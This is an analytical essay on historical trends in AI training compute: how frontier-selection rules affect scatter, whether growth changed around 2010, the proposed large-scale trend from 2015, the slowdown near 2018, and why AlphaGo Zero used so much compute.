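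Sevilla and colleagues left out computation outside the final training run because papers seldom report it, but it can be most of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models.

If every developer used ten times as much compute for research as for final runs, including the research compute would raise the trend line by 1 OOM and leave the residuals unchanged. But the ratio probably varies. If it were spread evenly on a log scale between 3 and 30, independent of the size of the final run, it would add 0.08 to the variance and raise the typical frontier residual from 0.86 to 0.91 OOM. The range of 3 to 30 is only an illustration, since Epoch AI's estimate covers one company in one year.

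### How a top-N rule shrinks the scatter

Suppose a model counts as frontier if its training compute ranks in the top 3 at release, and the three largest models so far used 10²⁴·², 10²⁴·⁴ and 10²⁴·⁷ FLOP. The trend line for all models is at 10²⁴ FLOP, and it barely changes over the few weeks in which eight new models come out.

| Order of release | Log₁₀ of compute | Residual from the line for all models | Third-largest model so far | In the top 3? |
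|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | −2.0 | 24.2 | No |
| 2 | 24.6 | +0.6 | 24.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 23.4 | −0.6 | 24.4 | No |
| 4 | 25.2 | +1.2 | 24.4 | Yes |
| 5 | 22.6 | −1.4 | 24.6 | No |
| 6 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 24.6 | Yes |
| 7 | 23.5 | −0.5 | 24.7 | No |
| 8 | 25.8 | +1.8 | 24.7 | Yes |

The eight models have a standard deviation of 1.25 OOM, a factor of 18. The four that made the top three average 25.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.44 OOM, a factor of 2.8. The scatter is smaller because of the selection rule, not because training runs became more predictable. The rule dropped every model below the original line, and a line fitted to the remaining four would be more than 1 OOM above the original, near the middle of the group.

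The same effect could explain why real frontier models scatter so much less than notable models as a whole. The frontier fit in the 2024 analysis covered about 90 models, roughly 27% of the 333 notable models. The top 27% of a bell curve has half the standard deviation of the whole curve. The notable models' residual is 1.81 OOM, so selection alone would give a frontier residual of about 0.91. The actual frontier residual is 0.86, or 0.73 without the two AlphaGo systems. The calculation is rough because it assumes that frontier models were the same share of releases every year and that both groups grew at the same rate. Still, little of the difference seems to need another explanation, such as leading laboratories keeping pace with one another.

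Models that rank high by estimated compute are also more likely to have estimates that are too high. If all errors were as large as those in Epoch AI's "Likely" category, they would account for 11% of the variance among notable models. A model that appeared to be 3 orders of magnitude above the trend line would then be overestimated by about 0.3 orders of magnitude on average.

The growth rate in Epoch AI's frontier fits hardly changes when the frontier is defined as the top N models, for any N from 5 to 20. In a separate analysis of models since 2018, Epoch AI tried N = 5, 10 and 15 and again found no significant difference in the growth rate. These are good checks on the slope, but they are limited because each larger set of top models contains the smaller ones, so the sixteen fits share many of the same models and estimation errors.

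The tests don't show how N affects the scatter, because Epoch AI published the mean squared error only for the top 10. A larger N would probably increase the scatter, since it includes models further below the leader.

They also don't show whether a different kind of rule would give the same slope. Sevilla and colleagues identified large-scale models by their distance from the average of their time. Applied to Epoch AI's data, that rule gives growth of 3.7× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.4× to 4.0×, while the top-10 rule gives 5.3×. Between 2010 and May 2024, those two rates diverge by more than 2 OOM, compared with about a third of an OOM for the highest and lowest slopes in the top-N test.

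### Counting the models near the largest one

One way to measure the spread near the frontier without fitting a line is to count the models within a given distance of the largest. For each year, Epoch AI counts the notable models that used more than 10% of the compute of the largest training run, that is, those within 1 OOM of it. The median annual count since 2010 is three. The count has grown by about 11% a year, more slowly than the total number of notable models, but the trend is weak.

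Three models within 1 OOM of the largest is about what we would expect from the fitted scatter. The 333 notable models average about 23 a year. Among 23 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.81 OOM, an average of 2.6 fall within 1 OOM of the largest, counting the largest itself. So the count is not evidence that models cluster at the frontier or that the leader is usually far ahead.

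Epoch AI also looked at the whole distribution of compute relative to the largest run. It found many models with little compute and a few near the top, with no clear change in the pattern from 2010 to 2024. But single years differed enough that replacing the 2010 distribution with the 2017 one changed the forecast number of future models above a given compute threshold by up to a factor of two.

Counting the models within 1 OOM of the record avoids any argument about the slope of the trend line, but the result depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero. On the older estimates, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model, so they were the only two within 1 OOM of the record immediately after AlphaGo Zero's release. On the current estimate, AlphaGo Zero used about a tenth as much as Google's translation system GNMT from the year before, so it would not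 have set a record. The count for 2017 would then depend on which other models came close to GNMT.

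## Did the trend change around 2010?

Training compute grew much more slowly before 2010 than it has since. Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled every 21.3 months (about 1.5× a year) from 1952 to 2009 and every 5.6 months (about 4.4× a year) from 2010 to 2022. The timing of the change is less clear, as is whether growth switched from one steady rate to another or had been speeding up for decades.

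### Two growth rates

In a 2019 addendum to OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, Girish Sastry and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from fewer models. They added ten papers from before 2012 to the original 15 systems.

| Source | Period | Models | Doubling time, with 95% interval (months) | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 (16.2 to 31.3) | 0.17 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 (15.6 to 25.0) | 0.18 |
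| OpenAI | 1959–2012 | 10 | about 24 | 0.15 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 (5.0 to 6.2) | 0.65 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.7) | 0.63 |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 | 1.06 |

The two analyses give similar early rates but different later ones, mostly because they cover different years. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted only the 31 models from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives a doubling time of about two years before 2010 and six months since, but it uses Epoch AI's database, so it isn't independent confirmation.

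The later growth rate can't have held for long before 2010. If the 2010–2022 trend line is extended backwards, it predicts training compute of a single floating-point operation (FLOP) in 1986. Epoch AI lists 6.7 × 10⁸ FLOP for that year's best-known paper on back-propagation, the standard way of training neural networks. No plausible error in the early estimates is large enough to explain the difference.

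The early rate roughly matches Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers could have sustained that rate by periodically replacing their computers at a similar cost. Hardware didn't improve much faster after 2010. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) estimates that compute per dollar rose 50- to 200-fold in fifteen years, or 0.11 to 0.15 OOM a year. That is about a fifth of the growth rate of training compute since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute to higher spending. Sastry and colleagues also thought willingness to spend was part of the explanation. They saw little sign of AI's booms and busts in the early data.

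### The cost of missing a change of slope

In 2010, a forecaster extending the old trend of 0.17 OOM a year would have predicted that training compute would grow by 2.0 OOM, or about 100-fold, over the next twelve years. At the later rate, it grew by 7.7 OOM, which would have taken 46 years at the old rate. The forecast would have been too low by 5.7 OOM, a factor of about 500,000. Even with the fastest early rate and the slowest later rate inside the 95% intervals, it would have been too low by 4.3 OOM. By comparison, the typical residual around the 2010–2022 line is only 1.3 OOM.

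The error would have been hard to notice at first. The two lines move apart by 0.475 OOM a year, so the average model takes 2.7 years to be one typical residual above the old line. AlexNet was 2.9 OOM above the old line, but two language models Google published in 2007 were even further above it, and they were not the start of a trend.

Fitting one line across the whole period causes a different problem. Take 19 models spread evenly from 1952 to 2010 and 98 spread evenly from then to 2022, as in the fits by Sevilla and colleagues. Give them growth rates of 0.17 and 0.645 OOM a year, with no scatter at all and no jump between the two periods. The best single line rises 0.25 OOM a year and leaves these residuals:

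| Start of | Residual from the single line (OOM) |
|---|---|
| 1952 | +2.4 |
| 1970 | +0.9 |
| 1990 | −0.7 |
| 2000 | −1.5 |
| 2010 | −2.4 |
| 2016 | 0.0 |
| 2022 | +2.3 |

Every model from mid-1981 to the end of 2015 is below the line, and every later one is above it. Real models scatter, so the runs would be less uniform, but around 2010 more than nine in ten models would still be below the line. If a single line were right and the residuals were independent, their signs would behave like coin tosses, and the chance of ten given models in a row sharing a sign would be about 1 in 500. Fitting the wrong line also raises the typical residual from 1.3 to about 1.9 OOM, which makes the models look more scattered than they are. An analyst could easily mistake runs like these for persistent shocks when they actually come from fitting the wrong line.

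The usual test for a break is the Chow test, which compares the squared residuals around one line with those around two:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

S₁ is the sum of squared residuals around a single line, S₂ is the sum around separate lines before and after the break, and n is the number of models. With the growth rates and scatter in the 2022 paper, a break at 2010 gives an F of more than 50. If the analyst had picked the date in advance, an F of about 3 would be enough to reject a single line at the usual 5% level.

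Analysts who don't know when a trend changed can test each candidate date. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of AI systems' research judgement, does this for a different trend. It calculates F at every release date with at least three models on each side and places the break where F is largest. Searching for the date adds uncertainty. The interval for the doubling time after the break is 2.3 to 4.8 months with the date fixed, and it widens to 1.7 to 5.0 months when the date is re-estimated for each bootstrap sample.

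### 2010 or 2012?

Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 from the history of the field rather than with a scan. Many accounts start the deep learning era in 2012 instead, when AlexNet beat traditional methods by a wide margin in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. AlexNet was a large network trained on graphics chips (GPUs), and the case for 2010 is that other models already had these features:

- **Size and depth.** Researchers had built networks at least as large since the early 2000s. By 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues had trained networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.
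- **GPU training.** A 2005 paper described the benefits of GPUs for large-scale machine learning. Researchers were training image networks on them by 2006, and a network with 100 million parameters by 2009.
- **Results.** Cireşan's networks made large improvements in recognising handwritten digits, and Tomáš Mikolov's 2010 language model beat all its competitors on a standard test.
- **Speech recognition.** Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton ran a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009. By early 2012, most leading speech groups expected it to bring major advances.

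OpenAI starts the modern era of training compute in 2012, partly because GPUs were uncommon in machine learning before then. Sevilla and colleagues write that GPU training was already common for large models by 2010, but few models were large, so both claims can be true.

The choice of date makes little difference to the growth rates. Starting the later period in 2012 changes its doubling time from 5.6 to 5.7 months, and ending the earlier period in 2011 instead of 2009 changes its doubling time from 21.3 to 19.6 months. Forecasters can therefore ignore the dispute over the date, although it matters to anyone who wants to credit AlexNet with the change.

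The compute data slightly support 2010 as the date of the change. On Epoch AI's list, the geometric mean of training compute was 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2009, 2 × 10¹⁵ in 2010 and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ in 2011. It therefore rose by 1.25 OOM in the two years before AlexNet, compared with the 0.34 OOM expected at the old rate. But the list has only five models for each of those years, and three of the 2009 models come from one project, so including a few different papers could change the result.

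AlexNet didn't set a compute record either. It took five or six days to train on two GPUs. The larger of Google's two 2007 language models, SB-LM, had used 1,500 processors and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three times as much compute as AlexNet. No model on the list used more compute than SB-LM until another Google language model in January 2013.

Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable jump in level at the transition. Their early line ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the later one starts at 10¹⁵, a gap of 0.7 OOM, or about half a typical residual. Extended backwards, the later line would meet the early one around mid-2008. So the change was in the slope, which is harder to date than a jump because the lines are close together for the first few years.

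### One accelerating curve?

The slower growth before 2010 and faster growth after it could reflect a steady acceleration rather than a sudden change, in which case two straight lines only roughly approximate a curve. Epoch AI raised this possibility in 2024 and left it for later work.

The early data are sparse and imprecise for this test. Nineteen models in 58 years is about one every three years. OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in its pre-2012 estimates, but aimed to be within a factor of two or three for later models. Epoch AI's newer list has compute figures for 62 models from before 2010, but none from between November 1966 and September 1975. About 60 other early models on the list have no compute figure.

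A line through the 62 models gives an early doubling time of 20 to 21 months, almost the same as in the smaller sample. Sevilla and colleagues had expected that adding more models would lengthen it slightly, because obscure recent papers are easier to find than obscure old ones. The typical residual around the line is 1.8 OOM, as large as for notable models since 2010. In 1960, for example, one version of the perceptron, an early neural network, used about 100,000 times as much compute as ADALINE, a network that Stanford researchers described three months later.

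Splitting the early models at the start of 1987, soon after the back-propagation paper, suggests that growth accelerated somewhat. The first two rows of this table come from lines fitted to the 62 models, and the last row is Epoch AI's own fit.

| Period | Models | OOM per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1986 | 15 | 0.10 | 36 |
| 1987–2009 | 47 | 0.24 | 15 |
| 2010–2025 | 428 | 0.67 | 5.4 |

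On these figures, training compute grew more slowly than Moore's law for the first few decades and faster after 1987. It matches Moore's law over the whole period partly because the slower and faster growth happen to average out. But the evidence for a change in 1987 is weak. The Chow test gives an F of 3.4, just above the 3.2 needed for a date fixed in advance, and 1987 was only one of many dates that could have been tested. The growth rate for 1987–2009 also depends a lot on Google's two 2007 models, and falls from 0.24 to 0.21 OOM a year without them.

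In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI compared an exponential with a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising and would become infinite at a finite date. Epoch scored the fits with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which combines closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. For notable models, the exponential scored 1351.9 and the hyperbola 1354.5, or odds of only about 4 to 1 in favour of the exponential. The hyperbola scored better in 24% of bootstrap samples.

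That comparison used only models from 2010 onwards, so it can't show whether a hyperbola or a switch between two exponentials better describes the long record. If growth switched from one exponential to another in 2010, the data after the switch would look like a simple exponential. A hyperbola fitted only to recent models may be far from the early ones. A proper test would fit both descriptions to all the models since 1950.

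Models since 2010 offer a partial test, because an accelerating curve should have kept getting steeper. The curve for notable models may have done so. Epoch AI estimates that their training compute grew 3.2× a year from 2010 to June 2020, but 4.1× a year when the data run to May 2024, and the newer fit to 2025 gives 4.7×. Some of that increase probably comes from the shortage of small recent models in the database. For frontier models, the estimate fell from 6.9× a year for the period up to June 2020 to 5.3× for the longer period to May 2024. The hyperbola also fit frontier models far worse than the exponential did, with a BIC 36.7 points higher, and it didn't fit better in any bootstrap sample. So if training compute was on one accelerating curve before 2010, the largest models have since stopped following it.

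## Did a separate trend of large-scale models begin in 2015?

The largest training runs grew unusually fast up to 2017, and the frontier has grown more slowly since. Sevilla and colleagues attributed this to a separate trend of large-scale models that began in late 2015. The evidence for a separate trend is weak, because the models they singled out look much like the top quarter of one widely scattered group. The evidence for the later slowdown is stronger, but its estimated size depends heavily on two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

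### From rapid growth to a standstill

The 3.4-month doubling time in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) comes from 15 systems. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez chose them because they were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold in about five years, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

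AlphaGo Zero didn't create this trend on its own. By OpenAI's figures, Google's translation system GNMT used about 14,600 times as much compute in 2016 as AlexNet did in 2012, a doubling every 3.5 months. But the GNMT figure is partly a guess. Google's production model trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the version whose compute OpenAI could calculate, but in one pass instead of ten, so it would have used 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied its estimate by 32, the geometric midpoint of that range. Multiplying by 10 or 100 instead would give a doubling time of 3.9 or 3.1 months.

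Even these hand-picked systems deviated a lot from their trend. OpenAI's post gives enough information to estimate the training compute of 12 of them, and a line fitted to those 12 rises 1.1 OOM a year with a typical residual of 1.1 OOM. One system, DeepMind's Atari player DQN, is 2.5 OOM below the line. Without it, the typical residual is 0.7 OOM, about the same as for frontier models in later data.

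OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, because the hardware for the largest training runs had a purchase price of only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Carey, in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), argued instead that growth would run into physical and financial limits within the decade. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2019), also expected the growth to prove unsustainable, and noted that the data covered only the best-funded projects, so the compute available to a typical talented researcher could follow a different path.

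The record then hardly moved. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems to OpenAI's list and found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, less than one doubling in 31 months. At OpenAI's rate, the record would have grown nearly 600-fold over that period, so GPT-3 was 2.6 OOM below the extended trend. In January 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the old rate couldn't last long and that a slowdown might already have begun.

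### Two lines instead of one

Sevilla and colleagues tried to reconcile the two findings by arguing that most models had stayed on one trend throughout, with training compute doubling every five to six months. In late 2015, they argued, large companies started a second trend with DeepMind's AlphaGo. Models on this trend used far more compute, but the amount doubled only about every ten months.

On this account, OpenAI's line started among regular-scale models and ended among large-scale ones, so it measured the increase from one trend to the other. The paper's own fits support this explanation. The regular-scale line is at 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP when AlexNet appears in September 2012, and the large-scale line is at about 2 × 10²² in December 2017. Going from the first value to the second takes a doubling every 3.3 months, although neither line rises nearly that fast. Lyzhov found much slower growth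 because he compared two models both on the large-scale line.

The gap between the large-scale and regular-scale trend lines shrinks from 3.1 OOM around the start of 2016 (4 × 10²¹ against 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP) to 1.5 OOM by early 2022 (6 × 10²³ against 2 × 10²² FLOP). This may be why the paper describes large-scale models as 10 to 100 times larger in its abstract, but as starting 2 to 3 OOM above the trend in its conclusion. If both lines kept their slopes, they would meet in about 2027, so the upper trend would look more like a long but temporary departure than a permanent second trend.

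The paper also considers a simpler explanation, a single trend that slowed down. When all its models are split at AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program of December 2017, the doubling time is 3.7 months before the split and 4.5 months after. A single fit to the whole period gives 5.7 months, which can be slower than either part only because the two lines don't meet. The earlier line ends at 10²¹ FLOP and the later one starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, a drop of 1.3 orders of magnitude at the split.

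Nothing in AI development explains a 20-fold fall in December 2017. The fall appears because a cluster of very large models just before the split pulled up the end of the earlier line, while the later line began with more ordinary models. The single-trend explanation doesn't depend on splitting the data at that date, so the fall is stronger evidence against the choice of date than against the explanation.

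Separating out the large-scale models doesn't fully remove the disagreement with OpenAI either. Over the same years, the training compute of regular-scale models alone doubled every 4.5 months (95% interval: 3.2 to 7.8). That is less than halfway from 3.7 to 5.7 months, and the interval includes both OpenAI's rate and the later one.

### Would a single group look the same?

Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large-scale models by eye. They then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice, and settled on the threshold of 0.76 standard deviations above other models of the time. (This distance is called a Z-score.)

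A threshold like this always produces an upper group, even if the models in it don't form a separate category. The paper repeats the analysis with two lower thresholds on 83 models, so the counts can be compared with those from a single bell curve.

| Threshold (Z) | Models above it | Expected from one bell curve | Doubling time of the models above it, with 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
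| 0.76 | 20 (24%) | 19 (22%) | 10.3 (7.6 to 21.9) |
| 0.60 | 26 (31%) | 23 (27%) | 10.7 (7.8 to 19.5) |
| 0.54 | 32 (39%) | 24 (29%) | 11.6 (8.3 to 22.1) |

The number of models with Z-scores above 0.76 again matches what a single group would produce. Above 0.54, there are eight more models than expected, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. But most of this excess comes from the twelve models between 0.54 and 0.76, where a bell curve would put about six. This counts against the two-trend hypothesis, because two distinct groups should have relatively few models between them.

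The paper notes this too, and lists 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side, which is a lot for a group of about 20. They include OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, its Dota 2 player OpenAI Five, and the poker program Libratus.

Besides counts, we can compare the two hypotheses by the gap between the two groups of models and the scatter within each. If a single bell curve had the same scatter as the paper's models since 2016, about 1.36 orders of magnitude, cutting it at 0.76 standard deviations would determine both the gap and the scatter within each part.

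| | Expected from cutting one bell curve | Implied by the paper's fits |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the groups | 2.3 OOM | 2.3 OOM (3.1 falling to 1.5) |
| Typical residual, regular-scale | 1.0 OOM | 1.1 OOM |
| Typical residual, large-scale | 0.65 OOM | 0.4 OOM |
| Variance removed by fitting two lines | 51% | 46% |

So a gap of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude needs no special explanation. Fitting two lines removes nearly half the unexplained variance, but sorting models into high and low before fitting would do that even if they all followed a single bell curve. The large-scale models do lie closer to their line than expected, but with only 19 of them, this is weak evidence of a distinct group.

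The slower growth of the large-scale models is another hint that they follow a separate trend. If the scatter stayed constant, the top of a single group would rise as fast as the whole group. Training compute doubled every 10.7 months for the large-scale models, compared with 6.7 for all models since 2016, but the 95% intervals (7.9 to 25.6 and 4.9 to 10.0) overlap. Changing the threshold hardly affects the large-scale doubling time, which the paper cites as some reassurance that the trend isn't noise. But the top 24% and the top 39% of a single group would also have similar growth rates, so this shows only that the result doesn't depend on the exact threshold, not that the large-scale models are a separate group.

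These comparisons don't rule out a second trend. A separate group of very large models would increase the overall standard deviation, which would lower those models' Z-scores and make the group harder to detect. The 83 models also provide no evidence about when a second trend began. The paper applied the rule only from 2016 onwards, but if all models followed a single bell curve, four or five of its 20 models from 2010 to 2016 would also have passed. Counting the earlier models that did pass, and checking how far above the rest they were, would test more directly whether a separate trend began in 2015.

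### The case for a real change

Sevilla and colleagues preferred the two-trend explanation partly because they thought companies had become willing to spend far more than earlier trends would have suggested. They cited rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020.

Those figures fall by more than half each time, which fits a burst of spending better than a lasting shift. The $35 million also seems to be a rental price. The essay *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that repeating DeepMind's smaller, three-day experiment would have taken 6,380 of Google's TPU chips and cost about $3 million at 2018 cloud prices. The larger experiment had about six times as many games and a network twice as deep, which brings the price to $35 million. Google owned the chips, so its own cost was probably much lower.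 OpenAI estimated that the hardware behind the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy.

The other reason was that two trends seemed to predict developments after 2017 better than one. But the large-scale line was fitted to data up to 2022, which included those developments. Extrapolating the 3.0-month doubling time of the seven large-scale models known in December 2017 would have missed GPT-3's training compute by even more than OpenAI's trend did.

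Models released after the paper give a fairer test. The large-scale trend line, extended to March 2023, reaches 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, released that month, used about 15 times as much compute, which puts it 1.2 OOM above the line, or about three times the typical residual. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released nine months later, was 1.3 OOM above it. The line was too flat, and the paper had warned that its slow growth might be noise.

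Record-setting models are better evidence of a jump, because identifying them doesn't require deciding where the large-scale group begins. The paper's trend line for records up to 2016 ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its line for later records starts at 4 × 10²¹, or at 10²¹ without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, a jump of 2.5 to 3.1 OOM. Some of this jump comes from the database having more models per year, about 3 before 2016 and 13 afterwards. The largest of 13 random draws from a bell curve would be, on average, about 1.1 OOM higher than the largest of 3 from the same curve. The remaining 1.4 to 2.0 OOM is too much to dismiss, although it is based on very few models.

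Such a jump has a plausible technical explanation. According to OpenAI, most leading results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips. From 2014 to 2016, researchers used 10 to 100, but adding more chips brought diminishing returns because of how they divided up the work. Around 2016 they found methods that could use many more chips effectively, including processing much larger batches of data at once, automated searches for better network designs, and self-play in games. Google's TPUs and faster connections between chips also helped. The limit on how many chips could be used effectively had held back every large project, and it became much looser within a year or two, at least for some uses.

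Sevilla and colleagues said they weren't confident in the distinction between regular-scale and large-scale models, and in a summary on their website they called the three eras one of their more speculative contributions. They also couldn't tell whether AlphaGo and its successors were a new category of flagship project or the continuation of an existing trend.

### The slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used the top-ten rule instead of a Z-score threshold. It compared a single straight line with two alternatives, one that allowed the growth rate to change at some date and one that also allowed a sudden jump in level. For each alternative, Epoch AI used the date that gave the lowest BIC, with at least ten models on each side.

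The table gives the results for the frontier and for the largest language models. Growth rates have 90% intervals, and the error is the cross-validated mean squared error.

| Models | Description | Change in BIC | Error | Typical residual (OOM) | Latest growth per year | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | One line | – | 0.74 | 0.86 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) | – |
| Top 10 | New slope | −38 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) | Jan 2018 |
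| Top 10 | New slope and jump | −44 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 4.4× (3.7 to 5.3) | Jun 2018 |
| Top 10 without AlphaGo Master and Zero | One line | – | 0.53 | 0.73 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) | – |
| Top 10 without AlphaGo Master and Zero | New slope | −21 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) | Jan 2018 |
| Top 10 without AlphaGo Master and Zero | New slope and jump | −19 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 4.8× (3.8 to 6.0) | Aug 2018 |
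| Top 10 language models since June 2017 | One line | – | 0.51 | 0.71 | 10× (8.3 to 12) | – |
| Top 10 language models since June 2017 | New slope | −15 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 5.0× (3.1 to 7.3) | Jun 2020 |
| Top 10 language models since June 2017 | New slope and jump | −16 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 6.7× (3.5 to 9.3) | Jun 2020 |

Epoch AI's preferred summary is that frontier growth slowed to 4.2× a year after 2018. A BIC gain of 21 corresponds to odds of about 35,000 to 1 in favour of the slowdown. Including the two AlphaGo systems raises the gain to 38 and the odds to about 170 million to 1. These odds assume that each model is independent evidence. Companies copy one another's plans and reuse their own hardware, so the true odds are certainly lower, though a slowdown of some kind still looks likely. A fit with a break also beat a single line for every definition of the frontier from the top 5 to the top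 20.

The break improves predictions much less. With all models included, it lowers the mean squared error by 15% to 19%. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, a change of slope lowers the error by 4%, and adding a jump makes it slightly higher than with a single line. Leaving out the two systems without adding a break lowers the error by 28%. Most of the scatter at the frontier therefore remains even if the slowdown is real.

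The two measures can give different results because BIC scores the fit on the same data used to fit the line, while cross-validation tests it on models left out of the fit. Epoch AI found a similar conflict for Google DeepMind's top models, where adding a break improved BIC by at least 26 but worsened the cross-validated error, so Epoch kept the single line.

A slowdown of this size is also hard to detect as it happens. If growth had continued at 5.3× a year from January 2018, instead of falling to 4.2×, the frontier in May 2024 would have been about 0.7 OOM higher, so the difference after more than six years is about the size of one typical residual.

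The choice of description matters more for forecasts. In the four fits with a break, recent frontier growth ranges from 3.3× to 4.8× a year, which compounds to between a 400-fold and a 2,600-fold increase over five years. The date of the break is also uncertain. Without the AlphaGo systems, the 90% interval runs from October 2016 to August 2019 for a change of slope, and from September 2014 to June 2020 if a jump is allowed. With them, the interval for a jump starts in December 2016, after the shift that Sevilla and colleagues saw in 2015.

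Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, found a slowdown in the same database using a different rule. He kept only models with at least 10% of the compute of the previous record holder. A line with a bend at around 2017 fit these models better than a straight line, by 32 points of BIC. Epoch AI considers this rule more sensitive to outliers. One unusual model can determine which later models are included. AlphaGo Zero, for example, raised the threshold for later models to 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, based on the older estimate of its compute (2.1 × 10²³ FLOP).

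Lohn also pointed to the growing delays between OpenAI's GPT models, of about 250, 500 and then 1,000 days. Longer gaps don't necessarily mean slower growth, because each step can be larger. GPT-4 used almost 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, so growth between them still averaged 4.5× a year. Lohn noted that the trend for all models might be smoother than the trend at the top. Epoch AI's fits are consistent with this, since a single line scored better than either kind of break for notable models as a whole.

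Epoch AI wasn't confident about what caused the slowdown, but suggested that researchers had previously been using far less compute than was available. Between 2010 and 2018, they could scale up quickly by adding chips to small clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build. This explanation fits OpenAI's description of the years before 2018.

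Sevilla and colleagues suggested several other reasons for slow growth among large-scale models:

- **Chip shortages.** Graphics chips in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price in 2021.
- **Engineering problems.** Developers had to split huge models across many chips, and mistakes were expensive. OpenAI found a bug in how it had filtered GPT-3's training data, but couldn't afford to train the model again.
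- **Budgets.** Google's T5 language model may have cost $10 million in cloud computing without being the largest run of its time.
- **Secrecy.** Companies may have trained larger models without publishing them.

The chip shortage began in 2020, so it can't have caused a slowdown in 2018, although it could have prolonged one.

### Did language models catch up?

Training compute for the top ten language models grew about 10× a year from June 2017 to May 2024, nearly twice as fast as the frontier of the whole field. Epoch AI thinks these models started from a low level, caught up with the frontier around mid-2020, and then had to slow to its pace. Its best estimate for the date of the slowdown is June 2020, a few days after GPT-3, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Growth after that was 5.0× a year, the same as Epoch AI's current figure for the largest language models since 2020.

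This slowdown has a different cause from the one around 2018. A field that is catching up can increase compute quickly by spending at levels and using chips that others have already shown to be worthwhile. Once it reaches the frontier, further growth has to wait for bigger budgets and better hardware, so growth slows even without a new obstacle.

But at least one early language model, GNMT, didn't start far behind. In September 2016 it used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 900 times as much as the first Transformer used nine months later. Epoch AI started its language analysis with the Transformer because it had only 21 earlier estimates. That start date leaves out GNMT and makes the early growth look steeper. From GNMT to GPT-3, the compute of leading language models rose 47-fold in 44 months, or only about 2.9× a year.

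The ranking may also exaggerate the catch-up. If it started from scratch in June 2017, the first ten language models after that would all have counted as top-ten, however small they were, while later ones would have had to exceed a rising threshold. So the catch-up probably applies better to Transformer-based models than to language models in general.

### Why AlphaGo Zero used so much compute

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, so it had to produce its own training data. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, and each step of the search usually required a pass through the neural network. It ran 1,600 simulations per move, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college.

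The larger of DeepMind's two experiments ran for about 40 days and produced 29 million games. At an average of 211 moves per game, that is 6.1 billion positions. The updates to the network covered 6.3 billion positions, so the program learned from each one about once on average. Learning from a position takes about as much compute as three forward passes, but producing it took up to 1,600 passes. Generating the games therefore used roughly 500 times as much compute as learning from them.

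The total can be checked against the older estimate. A forward pass took about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ operations, so the games required

6.1 × 10⁹ positions × 1,600 simulations × 3.3 × 10¹⁰ operations ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

This is slightly above the older estimate of 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, as expected, because some simulations reuse earlier results or reach the end of a game. Less is public about AlphaGo Master, but Epoch AI says most of its compute also went into simulated games.

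On the older figures, Epoch AI found no other model on this scale until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020.

### Should a study of volatility leave them out?

Epoch AI excluded both systems from its preferred frontier trend, which seems right for estimating growth. They fall near the middle of the period and used far more compute than the models around them, so including them makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. The estimated growth rate after the break therefore falls from 4.2× to 3.3× a year.

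The training compute figures for AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 also measure different things. AlphaGo Zero's older figure includes the compute used to produce its training data, whereas GPT-3's figure doesn't account for the effort people put into writing the text it learned from.

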